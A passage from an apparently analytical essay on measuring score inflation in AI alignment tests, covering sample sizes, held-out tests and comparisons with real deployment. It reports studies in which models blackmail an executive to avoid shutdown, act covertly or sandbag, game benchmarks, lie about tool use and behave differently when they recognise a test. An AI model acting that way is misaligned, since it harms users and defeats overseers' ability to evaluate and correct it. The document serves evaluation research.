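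If the developer is wrong about which items are risky, the estimate is still right on average but less precise. If both kinds of item had the same failure rate, the 40/60 split would require about 38% more items than an ordinary test to reach the same precision.

Kim and colleagues automated the search for risky items. They used math problems made from templates, in which a program fills in names and numbers. Failures were concentrated in a few values. On one template, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their program starts with random values and repeatedly shifts its sampling toward those that produce failures. It then weights the results to correct for this shift, as in importance sampling, and always draws some problems from the original distribution so that no weight becomes extreme. On one template, measuring Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with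 a relative error of about 1% took 156 times fewer runs. That accuracy would be more than enough to detect a doubling, and the method works through an ordinary interface.

An alignment test will rarely allow savings that large. Its scenarios seldom come from a template with a few adjustable values, and savings were much smaller where failures were less concentrated (3.7 to 16.4 times for one model and template). The risky values also differed by model, so a developer cannot rely on those found for another model. Classifying items as risky because they failed on the original test introduces regression to the mean, which a separate pilot or categories fixed in advance would avoid.

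Oversampling risky items has to begin before development, when the developer writes the original test or splits a pool of items at random. If an existing test of 500 items has only 50 risky ones, the developer can't increase that number later. The developer can still make both tests harder by adding the same pressure to every item, such as a tighter deadline or a larger reward for cheating. If this raises the failure rates to 5% on one test and 10% on the other, detecting the doubling takes only 432 items per test.

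However, results under added pressure apply to ordinary conditions only if inflation is similar in both. Suppose the model fails 4% of risky items on both tests, but its failure rate on ordinary items is 0.1% on the original test and 0.6% on the fresh one. With the shares above, the overall rate rises from 0.49% to 0.94%, but a test made only of risky items would find no inflation. Such a test can instead overstate inflation if developers mostly fixed failures on risky items, because the original scores may then be badly inflated on those items and hardly at all on the rest. Added pressure can also change a familiar prompt enough that the model no longer gives its trained response, which would hide inflation that exists under ordinary conditions.

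The weighted design does not need that assumption because it also includes ordinary items, but it loses most of its advantage if the inflation is in those items. In the case just described, it needs about 4,390 items per test, compared with 5,500 for a test with the pool's natural mix. A developer who can run only a hard test should report the gap as a result about hard items.

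## What have published comparisons been able to show?

Published comparisons show that some training reduces misbehavior in situations that developers kept out of training, and that training on material close to a test can lower the misbehavior rate on that test without improving behavior elsewhere. None could have shown whether a reported rate of 0.5% should be 1%. Some used tests that were too small or too different from each other, and others studied failures that were far more common. The comparisons with real conversations used much more data, but the gaps they found seem to come largely from differences between the test setting and real use.

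### Training close to the test

In Anthropic's blackmail test, a model handling a fictional company's email learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe several attempts to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged its failure rate over the blackmail test and two similar ones, in which a model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

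The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted lowered the average failure rate from 22% to 15%. They then gave a model extra instructions to think about ethics, collected its transcripts, and deleted the instructions before training. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

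However, training on these scenarios did not reduce misbehavior on a broader, held-out automated audit. Another kind of training used transcripts in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has nothing to gain and no action to take. Training on 3 million tokens of these transcripts lowered the misbehavior rate on the three tests as much as training on about 85 million tokens of the earlier scenarios, and the model also did better on the audit.

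Like Koretz and Barron's study of Kentucky's schools, this compares gains on two different tests. It is good evidence that a low blackmail rate no longer indicated good behavior in general. But the audit and the three tests measure different things on different scales, so nobody can subtract one result from the other to get a gap in percentage points. A fresh set of blackmail-like scenarios might not have revealed the problem, because the training covered thousands of new scenarios of that kind.

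Chen and colleagues found something similar when AI agents did the research. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, devised training methods to fix ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failure, they tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once, with one more hidden from them. When they optimized a single benchmark in a separate experiment, the improvement did not generalize. In both experiments, the agents knew only which benchmarks counted and how the model scored. They never saw any test items, so keeping the items secret is not enough to prevent a narrow fix.

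### Improvements that carried over

When the agents optimized several benchmarks together, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. If the training had made no difference, ten wins out of ten would be like ten heads in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Chen and colleagues chose the leading methods by their scores on the other benchmarks, so this selection did not inflate the hidden benchmark scores.

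The scores that the agents optimized are inflated, because each winner is the best of roughly 150 methods. As a rough upper estimate, suppose 150 equally good methods failed half the items on four benchmarks of 200 items each, independently of one another. The best average score would then be about 4.7 percentage points too high. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one of these resubmissions reached the top three.

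The study could not have detected small inflation. The benchmarks had about 200 items on average, and with two unrelated tests of that size, 80% power at a two-sided 5% level allows detection of these differences:

| True failure rate on one test | Smallest detectable rate on the other |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 64% |
| 10% | about 20% |
| 0.5% | about 5% |

The case in the last row did not arise, because Chen and colleagues excluded any benchmark on which the untrained model already scored above 0.9. They wanted failures with room for improvement. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the study provides no evidence about inflation in rare failures. The hidden benchmark also came from a different domain, format or set of scenarios, so a difference between the two scores would reflect any difference in difficulty as well as any inflation.

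A small test of the models' other abilities failed to detect a real decline. The researchers rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on a general benchmark lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 items, that rule misses any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, as the researchers note. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every method passed. A confidence interval for the difference itself would have excluded zero for any drop of at least 9.8 points, and perhaps for some smaller ones, so several of these drops were probably significant on their own. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for drops in all ten cases, even though some cases share an untrained model and so are not independent.

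The best-known result on held-out tests comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. They then tested it on 26 evaluations unlike its training, with more than 180 scenarios. The training reduced the rate of covert actions on these evaluations from 13% to 0.4%.

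Both rates come from held-out tests, so the difference between them measures improvement, not inflation. The model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested, and the experiments showed that this awareness makes covert actions less common, so the researchers could not rule out that part of the fall to 0.4% came from the model recognizing the tests.

### What a score near zero can bound

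Anthropic's later models did even better on the blackmail test and related tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the lookalike scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on all of these tests.

The strength of the 0% result depends on the number of runs, which the main text of *Teaching Claude Why* does not give. By the rule of three, 0% in 300 independent runs would put the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, and 0% in 3,000 would put it below about 0.1%.

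Those bounds apply only to the tested scenarios. If each of the three behaviors had only one scenario, passing all three would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% across such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say that 0% describes performance on their current tests and does not guarantee the same result on others.

The same arithmetic applies to the anti-scheming result. If 180 scenarios counted equally, an average of 0.4% could come from a single scenario in which the model misbehaved 72% of the time. For a model with no failures in 2,800 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.11% if the runs were independent, but 1.65% if they were spread over 180 scenarios and each scenario produced failures either always or never.

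Anthropic's tests were also not fully independent of development, because its researchers chose training methods for Opus 4.5 partly by watching the test scores. This can inflate the scores even though Anthropic did not train the model on scenarios like those in the tests.

Missing counts also make the differences between training methods hard to interpret. When the researchers skipped one step in preparing the advice transcripts, in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the failure rate was 19% instead of 1%. They credit the step with a 19-fold reduction. If each version had 300 runs, there would be 57 failures without the step and three with it, and Katz's interval for the ratio would be 6 to 60. The step clearly helps, but the factor of 19 is very uncertain. Skipping a different step raised the rate to 2%, which they describe as within the error bars. Reliably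 distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 runs of each version.

### Fixed tests and real conversations

OpenAI has also compared its tests with what its models did after release, and has published far more detail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. A model grader checked the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehavior.

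Part of the study concerns a set of tests that OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports the results in its system cards. They are the closest thing in these studies to a fixed test that developers keep using, and the paper gives both the test rates and the real ones for four successive models. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 they changed as follows:

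| Behavior | Unsafe replies on Challenging Prompts | Cases per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.7% → 5.7% | 11.4 → 39.0 |
| Harassment | 24.1% → 21.0% | 32.0 → 63.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4% → 0.0% | 31.0 → 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.1% → 1.3% | 5.6 → 3.7 |
| Sexual content | 5.4% → 6.7% | 69.4 → 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% → 3.4% | 2.4 → 12.3 |
| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 7.7 → 13.7 |
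| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 2.9% | 35.2 → 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.1 → 4.6 |

The hate row is the most suspicious, because the test rate halved while the real rate more than tripled. There were roughly 23 cases among 200,000 GPT-5 conversations and 273 among 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. The 95% interval for the real increase is 2.2 to 5.2 times, so chance can't explain it. Differences between users might explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it. When the researchers ran successive models on the same real conversations, the changes over the three releases multiplied to an increase of about 2.1 times.

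This may be score inflation, but the table as a whole gives only weak support for it. The test rate fell further or rose less than the real one for six of eight behaviors, leaving out extremism, where the test never found a failure. If each behavior were a coin toss, six or more of the eight would go this way 14% of the time. Regression to the mean also favors improvement on these prompts, because OpenAI picked ones that earlier models had failed on. The prompts are also much harder than ordinary conversations, so a model could improve on them and still get worse on easy ones.

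The extremism row shows another limit of a fixed test for rare behavior. All four models scored 0.0% on Challenging Prompts, so it could not detect any of the changes in real use. This affects one of the paper's main results, a comparison of 13 cases in which the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times. The researchers' own forecasting method predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. The new method was right in all five cases where the two disagreed, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06 by the exact coin-toss rule. Three of those five cases involved extremism, for which Challenging Prompts had produced no prediction.

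### Forecasts with enough data and the wrong setting

The new method is deployment simulation. The researchers take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, let the unreleased model write the next reply, and grade it. They use the share of bad replies to forecast the real rate, then check the forecast after release with the same grader.

For GPT-5.4 they registered their plan in advance, including the smallest rate at which they should notice a new kind of misbehavior. The number comes from a short calculation:

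1. Assume that the audit finds any new kind of misbehavior that occurs at least ten times in the sample.
2. Allow for up to ten new kinds and a total 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each.
3. Find the expected count at which nine or fewer cases have a probability of 0.5%. Under the Poisson formula it is 20.
4. Divide by the 700,000 conversations, which gives 0.00286%.

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. If none of 700,000 conversations contained a given behavior, the rule of three would put its rate below about 0.0004%, almost seven times lower than the preregistered threshold. The threshold is higher because it allows for ten unknown behaviors and doesn't assume that the audit would notice a behavior that occurred only once. It does assume that the audit would notice a behavior that was common enough, which is hard to verify.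 The evidence is that, in simulated conversations, the audit would have caught one fairly common behavior from an earlier release.

That behavior is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. It also produced the largest error among the GPT-5.4 forecasts. These are some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
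|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Calculator hacking tripled, although the forecast suggested it would become much rarer. The observed rate of 35.2 per 100,000 is about 246 cases in 700,000 conversations, with an interval from 31 to 40 per 100,000. If the forecast came from 200,000 simulated replies, its rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is about three cases, with an interval that reaches only 4.4 per 100,000. The difference between the two rates would be statistically significant at any reasonable level.

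This 21-fold gap has little to do with score inflation. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, so that the model and conversations matched, most of the error remained in the forecasts that had been far off. That error must have come from the simulation itself. They mainly suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT. They estimate that with a perfect match, the largest remaining error for any behavior would have been about 2.5-fold. A developer who compared the two rates and looked only at the p-value would have wrongly blamed score inflation.

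The study also compared the forecasts with a simple baseline, which assumed that each behavior would stay as common as it was in the previous model. The forecasts had a lower error for 11 of the 20 behaviors but not on average (p = 0.66), so the study did not support its main hypothesis. They did better than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts for six of nine behaviors (p = 0.047). That p-value was 0.135 with the forecasts registered before the release, and 0.006 after the researchers improved the simulation, still without having seen the outcomes. It rose to 0.047 when they corrected a mistake that had weakened the rival forecasts. Because they made this correction after seeing the results, they do not count 0.047 as confirmation. Few studies report enough for a reader to trace such changes, which show how much a result near 5% can depend on small decisions.

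### When models do worse on the test

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite of score inflation. It examined how agents on long tasks respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved well less often in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. If there were no true difference and the models were independent, the probability of six results in the same direction would be 1 in 32.

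The proposed explanation is that models mistake the purpose of the test. An agent may treat a locked file as a puzzle to solve when the evaluators want to see whether it respects the lock. The models with the largest gaps also stated a wrong purpose most often in their reasoning. In an experiment, telling the agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose substantially raised their success rate, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

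Awareness of a test can also make a model look better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls tentative, on a task where models tend to cheat. The experiment added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, which hints at the purpose of the test. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%. Detecting a fall from 34% to 7% takes about 30 runs in each condition, but detecting one from 57% to 53% takes about 2,400, so Fable 5.1 may have reacted a little as well.

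Models have many opportunities to react this way. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled 99% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5% of real conversations. On a set of tests from the anti-scheming study, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation in 27% of about 10,000 runs. Nearly all of those mentions came from one test, which supplied about 6,000 of the runs, so the 27% reflects that test much more than the other 14.

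These effects can hide inflation when a developer compares a test with real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations but in 2% of fresh test scenarios, because it misunderstands their purpose. On the original test, it misbehaves in only 1.5% of scenarios, because its developers trained it on similar ones. The original test then overstates real misbehavior by half a percentage point, even though the model's score is inflated by the same amount compared with fresh scenarios. Comparing the original test with a fresh one avoids this problem, provided the model reacts to both in the same way.

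A developer who compares a test with real use should therefore run a two-sided significance test. A one-sided test for inflation would have missed the consistent gap in Hsu and Arnesen's six models. A two-sided test needs moderately more items, about a quarter more on each side of the comparison in the example of 0.5% against 1%.

### Large reductions and small inflation

Alignment training may well do what its developers say. Several kinds of training improved behavior on tests unlike the training itself, and OpenAI reports that improving its models on evaluations built from real incidents also made them safer in production. It is unlikely that all of these improvements came from models fitting particular test items.

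The doubters can accept every one of these results. Large reductions are easy to detect, and inflation in what remains is not, as the same formula shows for 80% power at a two-sided 5% level:

| True rates to tell apart | Independent runs needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 22% and 3% | 44 |
| 13% and 0.4% | 58 |
| 22% and 15% | 480 |
| 3% and 1% | 766 |
| 0.8% and 0.4% | 5,850 |

The first two numbers are slightly too low, because the smaller rate would produce at most one failure. A study with a few hundred runs can still clearly establish the reductions in the first two rows, but it has almost no chance of detecting that a remaining rate of 0.4% should be 0.8%.

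The two positions concern different questions, whether the training worked and whether the score is accurate. If fresh blackmail-like scenarios had shown a 3% failure rate for the version of Claude Sonnet 4 that scored about 1%, 19 of the 21 points of improvement would be real, and Anthropic would be right that the training worked. But users would encounter the behavior about three times as often as the score suggests. That difference matters most when deciding whether to let the model act unsupervised, while the size of the real improvement matters most when choosing a training method.

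Only the deployment study had enough data to detect a doubling at rates well below 1%. If a behavior occurs 20 times in 100,000 replies, 200,000 conversations contain about 40 cases, more than the roughly 33 needed on each side of the comparison. But the study's forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 across three releases. If score inflation hid half of a model's misbehavior, the twofold difference would barely stand out from that error. More conversations would not help, because most of the error was not due to chance.
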